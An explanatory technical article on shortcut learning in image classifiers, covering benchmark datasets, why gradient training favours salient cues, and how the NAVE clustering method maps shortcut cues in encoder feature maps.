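# Shortcut learning in image encoders and how to detect a shortcut that dominates the internal representation

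## Shortcuts, encoders and the meaning of saturation

Shortcut learning happens when a model solves its training task with a cue that has little to do with the task its makers intended. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair deliberately built such a case in *Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation*. They trained a ResNet50, a standard image network, to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from a single hospital, and they stamped a small black box at a random place on every training image without pneumonia. A model trained on these images can learn to respond to the state of the lungs, as a radiologist would want, or it can learn to output "healthy" whenever a box is present. The box is the cue, the image property that a shortcut relies on, and the lung tissue is the core feature, the evidence that the model is meant to use.

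The network has two parts, an encoder that turns the image into internal features and a classifier head that turns those features into class scores. The encoder is a chain of blocks. Each block outputs a feature map, which is a coarse grid over the image with a list of numbers (activations) at every position. Early blocks mostly represent edges and fine texture, while later blocks represent more abstract content. At the end of a ResNet50, each position holds 2,048 numbers. The network averages these over all positions into one vector *z*, and the head computes a score for each class as a weighted sum, *w* · *z* + *b*, where the weights *w* and the offset *b* are specific to the class.

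Boubekki and colleagues studied how the box affects the feature maps, whereas people who audit such a model usually check whether it changes the score. Their method, NAVE (Neuro-Activated Vision Explanations), groups grid positions with similar activations. In the models trained with the box, the group tied to it spread well beyond the box, which they call shortcut saturation.

### What counts as a shortcut

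*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition of a shortcut, which is a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding test conditions. The paper starts from all the rules that map images to labels, most of which do not fit even the training data. Some fit the training images but not new images from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. The rules that fit both include the shortcuts and the intended solution, but only the intended solution still works when the test images differ systematically from the training images (an out-of-distribution test).

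In a toy example from Geirhos and colleagues, a network has to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network can therefore classify these images by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The fully connected network they trained used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the shapes around.

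An ordinary held-out test set could not have exposed this shortcut, because position and label are linked in the same way there. The training data also doesn't mark shape as the right answer and position as the wrong one, so "intended" refers to what people want from the model. The definition covers only the rule that leads from image to label. A model can therefore rely on a shortcut whatever its internal features look like, and a claim of saturation needs separate evidence.

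Shortcuts also arise without anyone planting them. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

Many papers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in 1907 that it was reacting to involuntary movements of its questioners. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, carried the name over to classifiers that get the right answer from the wrong evidence. (The "shortcut connections" inside a ResNet are something else: wiring that adds a block's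 input to its output.)

### The usual test beds

Researchers who study shortcuts need data in which they know the cue, and they return to the same few datasets.

Waterbirds is a dataset of birds cut out of one photo collection and pasted onto backgrounds from another. The task is to tell water birds from land birds. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on the matching background. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) lists 3,518 training images of land birds on land and 185 on water, and 1,037 of water birds on water and 55 on land. In the test set, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds.

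The ISIC archive holds real photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions, many with artefacts such as rulers, surgical marks, dark borders and coloured calibration patches. Le and colleagues study the patches as a cue. In their training data, 47% of the benign images and none of the 1,571 malignant images have a patch, so they insert patches into malignant test images to test the effect. This is close to the black-box case, except that the cue appears in every healthy hospital X-ray but in only about half of the benign skin images.

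CelebA is a large set of celebrity photographs annotated with attributes such as hair colour, glasses and gender. The common shortcut task is to predict blond hair, with gender as the cue, because blond men are rare in the collection. Colored MNIST, which exists in several versions, tints small images of handwritten digits so that colour predicts the label in training but is misleading at test time. It is useful because the experimenter can set the strength of the correlation exactly, and the digit and its colour are clearly distinct features.

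Average accuracy hides shortcuts in all of these, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of class and cue where the model does worst. Le and colleagues measured 88% average accuracy and 63% worst-group accuracy for a ResNet50 on Waterbirds.

### Four claims about a cue

Discussions of shortcuts tend to run together four statements that need different evidence:

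1. The cue is in the data.
2. The encoder encodes it, so that one can read its presence off the features.
3. It dominates the representation, meaning that it accounts for an outsized part of how the features are organised.
4. The prediction depends on it, so that changing the cue changes the output.

A cue can be present in the data without reaching the features. Photographs of cartons in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled web images, often have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle and a domain name or timestamp in the bottom right corner. Both could serve as shortcuts for the class "carton". But the usual preprocessing crops images to their centre and removes the corner, so Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, consider it unlikely that models learn the timestamp. They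 infer this from the cropping and do not probe for the timestamp directly, but the inference is sound where the crop removes the timestamp, because the network never receives those pixels. The central watermark survives the crop, and the widely used VGG16 network does exploit it.

An encoder can encode a cue without that cue dominating its representation. The standard test for encoding is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the cue from the frozen encoder's features. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) probed six general-purpose and medical encoders and recovered the patient's sex from chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.942, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Such a cue may take up very little of the representation. For example, suppose an encoder has 2,048 uncorrelated features, each with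 a variance of 1, and along one direction the men all lie near +1 and the women near −1. A probe would separate them almost without error, even though that direction holds only 1/2,048 of the total variance, about 0.05%.

Encoders differ in how strongly patient sex shows up in their leading principal components, the directions in which the features vary most. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* compares two encoders along their first four components. In a chest X-ray foundation model (a large encoder trained for reuse across many tasks), the distributions for male and female patients were clearly shifted apart in all four. In a model trained for disease detection on the public CheXpert dataset, there was no obvious separation. Sex may well be decodable from the CheXpert model too, along a direction of lower variance, but a plot of the leading components would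 not show this.

In principle, a cue can easily dominate the representation without affecting the prediction. The head computes *w* · *z*, so if it gives the cue's direction zero weight, the cue has no effect on the score, however strongly the features encode it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) make a related point in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. In their toy example, sorting objects by colour and sorting them by shape use the same two features in different combinations, so the answer to one task does not help with the other. They conclude that finding information in the encoder's last layer is not enough to show that the head uses it.

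Measured examples are harder to find. The nearest one is in the Waterbirds results of Le and colleagues. They used t-SNE, a technique that tries to keep neighbours together, to map the last-layer features of a vision transformer in two dimensions, and found that images cluster more by background than by kind of bird. The same model labelled close to 99% of its training images correctly. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird on the wrong background, and 99% accuracy leaves room for about 48 errors, so the model must have labelled at least 190 or so of those 240 correctly, even though the map groups them by background. However, the model may simply have memorised these exceptions (its worst-group accuracy on test images was 65%), and a t-SNE map can suggest dominance but not measure it.

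In another experiment from the same paper, Le and colleagues froze a ResNet18 encoder trained on the skin images and refitted only the head, on data balanced between the groups. Accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch, the worst group, rose from 37% to 51%, but this does not show that the predictions depend less on the patch. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch also rose, from 57% to 75%, so the gap between the two groups grew from 20 to 24 percentage points. The new head mostly classifies more lesions as malignant, and accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 92% to 81%.

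The four claims also don't form an ordered scale, because a prediction can depend on a cue that is far from prominent. Kim and colleagues used linear regression to remove each of 24 patient attributes from the features and measured how much worse a classifier then detected findings such as oedema. Removing sex, the attribute they could decode best, lowered AUROC by less than 0.001. Removing heart failure, which they could decode only at 0.774, lowered it by 0.018, the largest drop. These results are associations, and the removal was only linear, so a small neural network could still recover sex from the cleaned features at 0.97. Still, ranking the attributes by how well a probe decodes them would have put sex first among the suspected shortcuts.

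The original Clever Hans classifier is a more extreme case. Roughly a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC, a popular benchmark, have a copyright watermark in the lower left corner. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) recounts that the classifier failed once the watermark was removed. According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, it was built on Fisher vectors, a hand-designed summary of local image patches. Its predictions therefore depended on the watermark even though it had no deep encoder for the watermark to dominate.

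### Three senses of saturation

Shortcut saturation is a form of dominance. The term comes from Boubekki and colleagues, who define it using "concepts", which are clusters of grid positions with similar activations and need not match any human idea. Colouring each position by its cluster gives a concept map. Shortcut saturation occurs when a learned cue in a test image takes up a far larger share of the encoder's concept structure than of the image. The cue must be learned because if a box spreads just as widely in the concept map of an encoder trained without it, the spread is an effect of the box or the method, not of a shortcut.

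Boubekki and colleagues give no numerical threshold for "far more". If a box covers 1% of an X-ray and its concept covers 15%, most people would probably call this saturation. If the concept covers 3%, they might reasonably disagree. Boubekki and colleagues also write that the shortcut dominates the concept structure while the rest of the image, including the lungs, stays largely intact. Both can be true only if the dominance is local, meaning that the cue's concept takes over a neighbourhood while other regions keep theirs. This is a narrower claim than that the encoder represents only the box. It also does not establish what the model will predict, because retraining the head does not alter a NAVE map.

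Layer saturation is an older and unrelated quantity. *Spectral Analysis of Latent Representations* (Shenk, Richter and colleagues, 2019) defines it as *s* = *k*/*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions in a layer and *k* is the number of principal directions needed to capture 99% of the variance of its outputs over a dataset. A layer of 64 units that needs 16 directions has a saturation of 0.25. Saturation rises with harder tasks and falls with wider layers, so it can be used to judge whether a network is the right size. *Feature Space Saturation during Training* (Richter, Shenk and colleagues, 2021) kept the ratio but tested the cut-off by projecting each layer's output onto its leading directions and looking for the point at which accuracy fell. In the networks they tried, an average saturation of roughly 20% to 30% worked best.

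This figure describes a layer over a whole dataset and doesn't refer to any particular cue or image. It can fall when shortcut saturation rises. For example, a layer with 100 directions, each with a variance of 1, needs 99 of them to reach 99% of the total variance, so *s* is 0.99. If a cue raises the variance of one direction to 9,801 while the other 99 stay at 1, that direction alone holds 99% of the total. *s* then drops to 0.01, and the layer counts as almost unsaturated even though the cue dominates it.

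Finally, gradient saturation means that a score barely responds to changes in its input. Many classifiers turn a raw score into a probability with the sigmoid function, which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Suppose the black box raises the raw score for "healthy" to 10. The probability is then 0.99995, and the slope of the curve is about 0.000045, compared with 0.25 at the midpoint. Making the box slightly fainter barely changes the probability, so a gradient-based explanation can underrate the box's influence. At this raw score, the slope is the same whether the box's concept covers 1% of the image or half of it.

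## Why image encoders learn shortcuts

The flat end of the sigmoid curve also helps to explain how shortcuts form during training. Gradient descent changes a network's weights a little at a time in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. The slope of this loss with respect to the raw score has size 1 − *p*, so an image that the model classifies correctly with 99% confidence changes the score only a fiftieth as strongly as an image at 50%, whatever made the model confident. In the X-ray example, once the black box alone brings *p* close to 1, the encoder learns almost nothing more about lungs from the healthy images.

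### A two-feature illustration

Suppose each image has a label *y* of +1 or −1 and two features, a cue with the value 3*y* and a core feature with the value *y*. Both identify the class perfectly, but the cue's values are three times as large. The model has one weight per feature, both weights start at 0, and the step size is 1.

At the start, *p* is 0.5 for every image. Each step increases a weight by (1 − *p*) times the size of its feature, so the first step raises the cue weight to 1.5 and the core weight to 0.5. The score for the correct class is then 3 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 5, which makes *p* 0.993. The second step therefore adds only 0.0067 to the core weight, compared with 0.38 in a model without the cue.

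| | Trained with the cue | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Core weight after 1 step | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Core weight after 2 steps | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Core weight after 100 steps | 0.70 | 4.6 |
| *p* after 100 steps, on a test image with no cue | 0.67 | 0.99 |

If a test image has the wrong cue, the model trained with the cue gives the correct class a probability of about 0.004.

Most real cues have exceptions, which change the outcome. If the cue points to the wrong class in 5% of the images, the first step raises the cue's weight to 1.35 and the core weight to 0.5. The model then gives the correct class a probability near 1 on the other 95% of images and near 0 on the exceptions. The exceptions therefore supply about 83% of the gradient for the core weight, and they push the cue's weight down. With enough training, the cue's weight settles near 0.49 while the core weight keeps growing,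 and the model classifies every image correctly.

This tiny model uses the core feature only because it has no other way to fit the exceptions. A large network can memorise them instead. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show this in a linear task that has a perfectly predictive stable feature and a shortcut with artificially enlarged values. Their model used the shortcut on the images where it held and overfitted to the rest. Its training loss was around 10⁻⁹, so the optimisation had not got stuck. They attribute this to the max-margin bias of cross-entropy training, which favours the solution that separates the training images by the widest margin for a given size of weights. A feature with large values needs only a small weight to produce a wide margin, so this bias favours it.

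Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that the max-margin bias can't be the only cause. They analyse a linear network trained with squared error on data that fall into clusters, most of them organised by the cue. They use the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one image changes the output for another. The kernel splits the output into components, and the error in each component shrinks as *e*^(−ηλ*t*), where η is the learning rate, *t* is time and λ is the component's eigenvalue. The directions of large clusters have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them first.

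These directions also keep more weight once training has converged. If the cluster centres lie at right angles to each other, the weight of a direction has the size

π*m* / (σ² + π*m*²),

where π is the cluster's share of the images, *m* is the distance of its centre from the origin and σ² is the variance within clusters. Take a cluster with 47.5% of the images and one with 2.5%, and set *m* and σ² to 1. The weights are 0.32 and 0.024, a ratio of about 13. If σ² is only 0.001, they are 0.998 and 0.96, so the rare cluster counts almost as much as the common one. The imbalance therefore comes from variation among images of the same kind, which any real dataset has. Lim and colleagues also show that the cue can still dominate the decision boundary when a penalty keeps the margin small.

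One test of the idea used a small convolutional network that had to sort digits into low and high, with a 3 × 3 patch in the corner as the cue. In the heatmaps, the components with the largest eigenvalues respond to the patch. This is close to the black-box case, but the components belong to the function the whole network computes, so the heatmaps don't show how much of any feature map the patch occupies.

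### Gradient starvation and simplicity bias

In the illustration, learning one feature removes the gradient that would have taught the network another. This effect is called *gradient starvation*. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where one feature occurs more often than another. If every image of a class contains one feature, only some contain a second, and neither occurs outside the class, the network will not confidently classify an image that contains only the second feature, even though that feature is a perfect sign of the class.

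In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained model's response to the second. They prove that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength, in networks so wide that their output is nearly linear in the weights. They also demonstrate it with a small network trained to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points. When the clouds overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. When the clouds were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal axis. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

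In their Colored MNIST experiment, a network trained in the usual way reached 91.1% accuracy in training and 23.7% on test images with the colours mostly reversed. However, a quarter of the images in this version of the dataset have wrong labels, so shape can predict the label at most 75% of the time, while colour predicts it 80% to 90% of the time in training. A model that uses colour is therefore using the better predictor, and this result alone is not evidence that it prefers easy features.

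They then replaced weight decay with a penalty on large output scores, which stops the network from becoming extremely confident based on colour alone. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%, although they chose the penalty's strength with access to the test condition. On blank images that had a colour but no digit, the network trained with weight decay and the one trained with the penalty both scored 9.4%, far below chance. Both had therefore learned colour, and the penalised network had learned shape as well. A training method can make predictions much more robust without removing the shortcut cue from the network.

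A related idea is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of networks to learn simple functions before complex ones, and sometimes instead of them. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested this on data with one simple feature and several complex ones. The simple feature was noisy but needed only a straight boundary, while the complex features predicted the label perfectly but needed a boundary with many pieces. Fully connected networks relied only on the simple feature and got 5% of the test examples wrong. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help. This is stronger evidence than the Colored MNIST result, because the features the networks did not use would have done better even on ordinary test data.

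Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, prove that when one direction in the input is enough to separate the classes with a straight boundary, a network with one hidden layer depends mainly on that direction, even if many complex features would make it more robust. They also found that models trained on Waterbirds depend on a low-dimensional projection of their inputs. This is consistent with a shortcut, but a model that relied only on the birds could also depend on a low-dimensional projection.

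### Predictive cues and available cues

A cue's predictivity is how well it predicts the label in the data. Its availability is how easily a model can extract it, which depends on the model as well as the data. A cue can be more available because it is large, high in contrast, repeated across the image or linearly related to the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) varied predictivity and availability independently.

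They generated synthetic inputs from two hidden features, a shortcut and a core feature that indicated the right class 90% of the time. They varied how often the shortcut indicated the right class, from just above chance to 90%, and separately multiplied its amplitude, in some runs to 64 times that of the core feature. Because the two features were correlated, even a statistically optimal classifier would make some use of the shortcut. They therefore calculated how much that classifier relied on it and counted only a trained model's reliance beyond that level as bias.

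When both features were 90% predictive, the networks preferred the one with the larger amplitude. When the difference in amplitude was big enough, they preferred the larger feature even if it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and in networks with nonlinear activation functions, and relatively weak in linear models.

Differences in the data explain why that last finding differs from the illustration above, where a linear model relied mostly on the larger feature. In the illustration, the two features agree on every image, so many combinations of weights fit perfectly, and the size of the features determines which combination training reaches. In the experiment, the classes overlap and a linear model has a single best solution, so making a feature larger only makes its weight smaller.

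Hermann and colleagues derive a rule for a two-layer network with ReLU activation. Each feature has an amplitude *a* and a class separation μ, and μ determines how well the feature predicts the class. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product *a*μ. For example, a shortcut with *a* = 2 and μ = 1 predicts the class correctly 84% of the time, and a core feature with *a* = 1 and μ = 1.5 does so 93% of the time. The products are 2 and 1.5, so the network is more sensitive to the shortcut even though the core feature is more predictive. The derivation assumes a very wide network and little spread within classes, and it approximates the ReLU kernel with a polynomial, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

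The same pattern appeared when a ResNet18 classified images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. The network relied too much on the circle when the circle was larger, even if the square was the better predictor. On Waterbirds, accuracy on birds with the wrong background improved when the researchers enlarged the birds, cut patches out of the background or removed its colour.

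Availability depends on more than size. The black box in the X-ray experiment covers few pixels, but it is uniform and sharply outlined, so it is probably far more available than the diffuse signs of pneumonia. Its random position is only a minor obstacle, since a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image.

### Whether a larger network helps

A network with enough capacity might learn the core feature as well as the cue. In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) compared a low-capacity model, softmax regression, which classifies directly from the pixels and has no hidden layers, with a high-capacity ResNet-56. They trained both on a version of Colored MNIST in which each of the ten digits has its own typical colour, and averaged the accuracy over ten runs.

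| Model | Training images | Coloured test images | Regular test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | Coloured | 0.970 | 0.617 |
| ResNet-56 | Coloured | 0.999 | 0.384 |
| Softmax regression | Regular | 0.899 | 0.908 |
| ResNet-56 | Regular | 0.969 | 0.996 |

The ResNet-56 could learn shape, since it scored 0.996 when trained on regular digits. After training on coloured digits, it did better than the simple model on coloured test images but worse on regular ones, so its greater capacity did not keep it from relying on colour.

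Comparing these two models can't show that capacity causes shortcuts, because they differ in almost everything, including depth and the way they process neighbouring pixels. The ResNet's results on regular digits also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.128. Its encoder may still have learned something about shape. The score of 0.384 is above the 0.1 expected from guessing, and an encoder can hold core features that its classifier head barely uses.

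A second test used small photographs from 200 classes, with a characteristic texture for each class. After training on these images, both models scored close to the chance level of 0.005 on regular photographs, so the difference between them vanished.

Other evidence does link capacity to shortcuts under certain conditions. Hermann and colleagues found more bias in deeper networks on the same data. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites a result by Sagawa and colleagues that larger models rely more on spurious features when those features carry more signal than the intended ones. A plausible reason is that a large network can memorise the exceptions to a shortcut one by one.

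Another experiment by Dagaev and colleagues fits this explanation. They put a coloured line of three pixels into 30% of the training images and tried to tell from a network's errors which images had it. With a tiny convolutional network, they identified 91.5% of the images correctly, because the network could learn to classify the images with the line but few others. With a ResNet-56, they got 70.0%, the same as always guessing that there is no line. The larger network had presumably fitted nearly all the images, so its confidence no longer separated those it had classified using the line from the rest.

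### Encoders trained without labels

Many encoders now learn from images without class labels, or from images with captions, and other people later add a classifier head for their own task. The encoder can still learn shortcuts without the labels for that later task, because its training task has easy solutions of its own.

SimCLR, a widely used contrastive learning method, makes two altered views of each photograph by cropping it, changing its colours and blurring it. It trains the encoder to produce similar outputs for the two views and dissimilar outputs for different photographs. The loss is again −log *p*, where *p* now measures how clearly the matching view stands out among all the candidates. A face in the middle of a photograph is enough to match the views if it survives both crops and looks unlike the faces in other photographs. The gradient then shrinks, so training does less to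 make the encoder represent the fish that the person is holding. The alterations can also suppress features more directly. A strong response to colour makes views with different colours harder to match, so training weakens that response even if a later task needs it.

CLIP, OpenAI's encoder for images and text, learns by matching images from the internet to their captions. Visible text in an image often helps it find the right caption, as do faces and other features that identify who or what the caption is about.

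Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for the consequences in CLIP, SimCLR, Barlow Twins (a method similar to SimCLR) and PubMedCLIP (a version of CLIP adapted to medical images). The figures below come from the 2024 preprint. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the work, reports that the paper has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

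The medical test combined two collections of chest X-rays. One, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), had no COVID-19 cases. The other, hosted on GitHub, had all the positive images and some negative ones. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP's features reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6% overall, but only 75.2% on the GitHub images, where it called 40% of the negatives positive. The researchers looked for the cause with BiLRP, which traces the similarity of two encoded images back to pairs of image regions. In the two example pairs they present, the similarity between COVID-positive scans came from written annotations on both. The false-positive rate is uncertain because the test set had only 25 negative GitHub images, ten of which were misclassified. A high rate is still what one would expect if the encoder groups scans by their annotations.

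With the other encoders, they trained simple linear classifiers to distinguish 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish from ImageNet. They then inserted a logo into every truck image. For the fish, they kept only the images that also showed people, and rebalanced the classes. A ResNet50 trained with labels served as the baseline. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, original | Fish, people present |
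|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The truck result is more convincing. Only CLIP lost much accuracy when the logo appeared, and CLIP is also the encoder for which BiLRP had highlighted a logo. Kauffmann and colleagues then removed the most text-responsive feature maps from an early layer of CLIP, and its accuracy with the logo rose from 80.5% to 85.0%. This ties the accuracy loss to those feature maps.

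The fish result is harder to interpret because the images with people are different photographs and may be more difficult. The baseline also lost 2 points on them. CLIP lost 2.7, hardly more, while SimCLR lost 3.6 and Barlow Twins lost 7.5.

Unwanted cues can also come from image processing. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) found that systems for spotting unusual images often respond to irrelevant details. The 2024 study includes PatchCore, which looks for faulty products by comparing features from a pretrained encoder with those of faultless examples. Its F1 score, a combined measure of missed faults and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.85 when the researchers switched to a smoother way of shrinking the images. The new images were higher quality but lacked fine pixel noise that the system had relied on. Blurring all the inputs raised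 the score to 0.96.

The study tested four image encoders, all versions of ResNet50. None belongs to the DINO family, which learns from images alone and does not push different images apart. It is unclear how far the results apply to DINO encoders or to much larger encoders.

In Kauffmann and colleagues' experiments, a linear classifier on Barlow Twins features identified the right one of 16 kinds of fish 75.6% of the time, even on images with people, when guessing would give about 6%. The features must therefore carry a good deal of information that distinguishes the fish, even if people account for most of the similarity between two photographs. This suggests a weaker claim than the one Kauffmann and colleagues draw from their BiLRP maps, which is that the encoders trained without labels focus on people and do not respond to fish features.

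## Mapping what an encoder groups together

BiLRP compares two images at a time. To see how far a black box's influence extends within a single X-ray, an auditor instead needs a map of which parts of the image the encoder treats alike. NAVE produces this map without using labels or changing the encoder's weights. Boubekki and colleagues first posted the method in 2024, and the current version dates from 2026.

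### The procedure

NAVE turns a set of images into concept maps in six steps:

1. Run each image through the encoder and keep the feature maps of the chosen blocks, usually the last one, two or three.
2. Enlarge the coarser feature maps by interpolation until they match the grid of the shallowest chosen block.
3. At every position, divide each block's vector of activations by its length, so that the new length is 1.
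4. Divide the result by 1 + *c*, where *c* is the block's number of channels (activations per position).
5. Join the vectors from the different blocks end to end, which gives one long row of numbers per position.
6. Cluster the rows from all the images with k-means and colour each position by its cluster.

k-means starts with *K* centres. It assigns every row to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its rows, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. This lowers the total squared distance between the rows and their centres, but the result can depend on where the centres started. A new image needs no new clustering, because each of its positions can join the nearest existing centre.

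Step 3 discards the strength of the encoder's response. The vectors (10, 0) and (0.1, 0) both become (1, 0), so a position with a weak response can end up in the same cluster as one with a strong response.

The clusters have no names, so an auditor finds out what a cluster contains by looking at the training patches whose rows lie closest to its centre. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024) describe an earlier form of the method in *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*. In an example from STL-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, they sorted the activations from all the bird photographs into ten clusters. Two of these mostly covered backgrounds, and one seemed to follow vertical edges. Cluster 8 covered heads, tails, eyes and long feathers, but also a watermark.

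They take this mixture as a sign that the model treats all these things as features of birds. The watermark is therefore a suspected shortcut, but the cluster alone doesn't show that the watermark affects any prediction. They also applied five saliency methods, which score how much each part of an image mattered to a prediction. On correctly classified birds, three of the five ranked cluster 8 highest. One of the three, LRP, gave it an average score of 0.328, against 0.182 for the other clusters. Integrated Gradients scored cluster 8 and the others almost equally, at 0.446 and 0.441.

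Some methods name their concepts automatically. *Insight* (2026) matches concepts to a large vocabulary of labels. It can do this because it works with encoders like CLIP, which represent images and text in the same space. An encoder trained only to detect pneumonia doesn't represent text, so someone has to look at the patches to name its concepts.

### A worked example

This example uses 200 images of 224 by 224 pixels, the last two blocks of a ResNet50, and *K* = 10. Boubekki and colleagues used the same blocks, number of images and *K* for X-rays, and 224 pixels is a common input size for this network.

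A standard ResNet50 has four main blocks. For an image of this size, the third outputs a 14 by 14 grid and the fourth a 7 by 7 grid. In a dilated version, the filters in the fourth block have gaps between the positions they take as input, so the block can cover a wide area without shrinking the grid. Both blocks then output 14 by 14 grids, so step 2 doesn't need to enlarge either one. Each grid position corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels, although its activations depend on a larger area.

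According to PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, the third block has 1,024 channels and the fourth has 2,048. Each joined row therefore has 3,072 numbers. With 196 positions per image, 200 images produce 39,200 rows, or about 120 million numbers, which take up roughly 480 megabytes at four bytes each. k-means reduces them to ten centres and one cluster label per position. In the finished map, each position covers about 0.5% of the image.

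The scaling in step 4 gives the third block's vectors a length of 1/1,025 and the fourth's a length of 1/2,049. Because k-means uses squared distances, the same difference in direction counts (2,049/1,025)² ≈ 4 times as much in the third block. So the third block gets about 80% of the weight and the fourth about 20%.

For example, suppose two positions have a cosine similarity of 0.8 in the third block and 0.2 in the fourth and last, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two vectors of length 1 with similarity *s* have a squared distance of 2(1 − *s*), so the squared distances are 0.4 and 1.6. After scaling, each block adds about 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ to the distance between the positions, even though they differ far more in the fourth block.

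According to the superpixel paper, this weighting is meant to balance deep and early blocks. Deep blocks have more channels, so they would dominate if the raw activations were simply joined, while too much weight on the early blocks makes the map follow edges. But step 3 already stops the deep blocks from dominating, since every vector has length 1 however many channels it has. Step 4 then gives more weight to the shallower blocks. For the last three blocks of a ResNet50, the weights are about 76%, 19% and 5% from shallowest to deepest, so the shallowest block, which is meant to add some detail, can largely determine the map.

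### Choosing blocks, clusters and images

The choice of blocks changes what the map shows. Boubekki and colleagues compared clusters from different depths of a ResNet18, a smaller relative of the ResNet50. Clusters from the earliest activations followed changes in colour and brightness, even with a larger *K*. Those from later blocks were simpler and more abstract.

One of their photographs shows a person with a car. STL-10 has a class for cars but none for people. When they included early activations, the person got a separate cluster at *K* = 5, but with only the last three depths, the person got one only at *K* = 10. They conclude that the person is less important to the model than the wheels are. However, another run with the same three depths and *K* = 5 divided the photograph differently, which they attribute to the random initialization of k-means. Because the clusters can change between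 runs, a single map is weak evidence for how important each concept is to the model.

They also overlaid ten runs and found that the borders moved but an average division of the image remained visible. In the later work, Boubekki and colleagues report no significant variation between runs. Hierarchical clustering avoids the random start by repeatedly merging the most similar groups, but it takes a lot of computation. Its simplest form compares every pair of rows, about 768 million pairs in the worked example.

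A third choice is which images to cluster together:

- Clustering one image gives the most detail for that image, but its colours have no fixed meaning in other images. It also always produces *K* clusters, whether or not the image has *K* distinct parts.
- Clustering all the images of one class makes the colours comparable within the class. It requires labels, and it can't show whether two classes share a cluster.
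- Clustering a mixed set gives one vocabulary for all the images, which is what an auditor needs to compare X-rays with and without a box.

When few clusters are available, k-means may not give a small cue in a mixed set its own cluster. Splitting a group into parts of *n*₁ and *n*₂ rows lowers the total squared distance by *n*₁*n*₂*d*²/(*n*₁ + *n*₂), where *d* is the distance between the two new centres. If 100 of the 39,200 positions in the worked example show the cue and lie at a squared distance of 1 from the rest, giving them their own cluster lowers the total by about 100. Splitting the other 39,100 positions in half lowers it by almost 980, even if the centres of the halves are only 0.1 apart in squared distance.

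A missing cluster is therefore not evidence that the encoder ignores a cue. An auditor who suspects that the encoder uses a particular cue can raise *K* or include more images that contain it. If none of the clustered images contain the cue, no cluster can form for it, and positions that show it in later images will be assigned to the nearest existing centre.

### PCA, matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders

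k-means is one of several ways to summarise activations. Put the rows into a matrix *A*, with one row per position. Most of the alternatives approximate it as a product,

*A* ≈ *UW*,

where each row of *W* describes a concept and each row of *U* lists how much of each concept a position contains. In k-means, every row of *U* has a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so a position belongs to exactly one concept. The alternatives allow mixtures.

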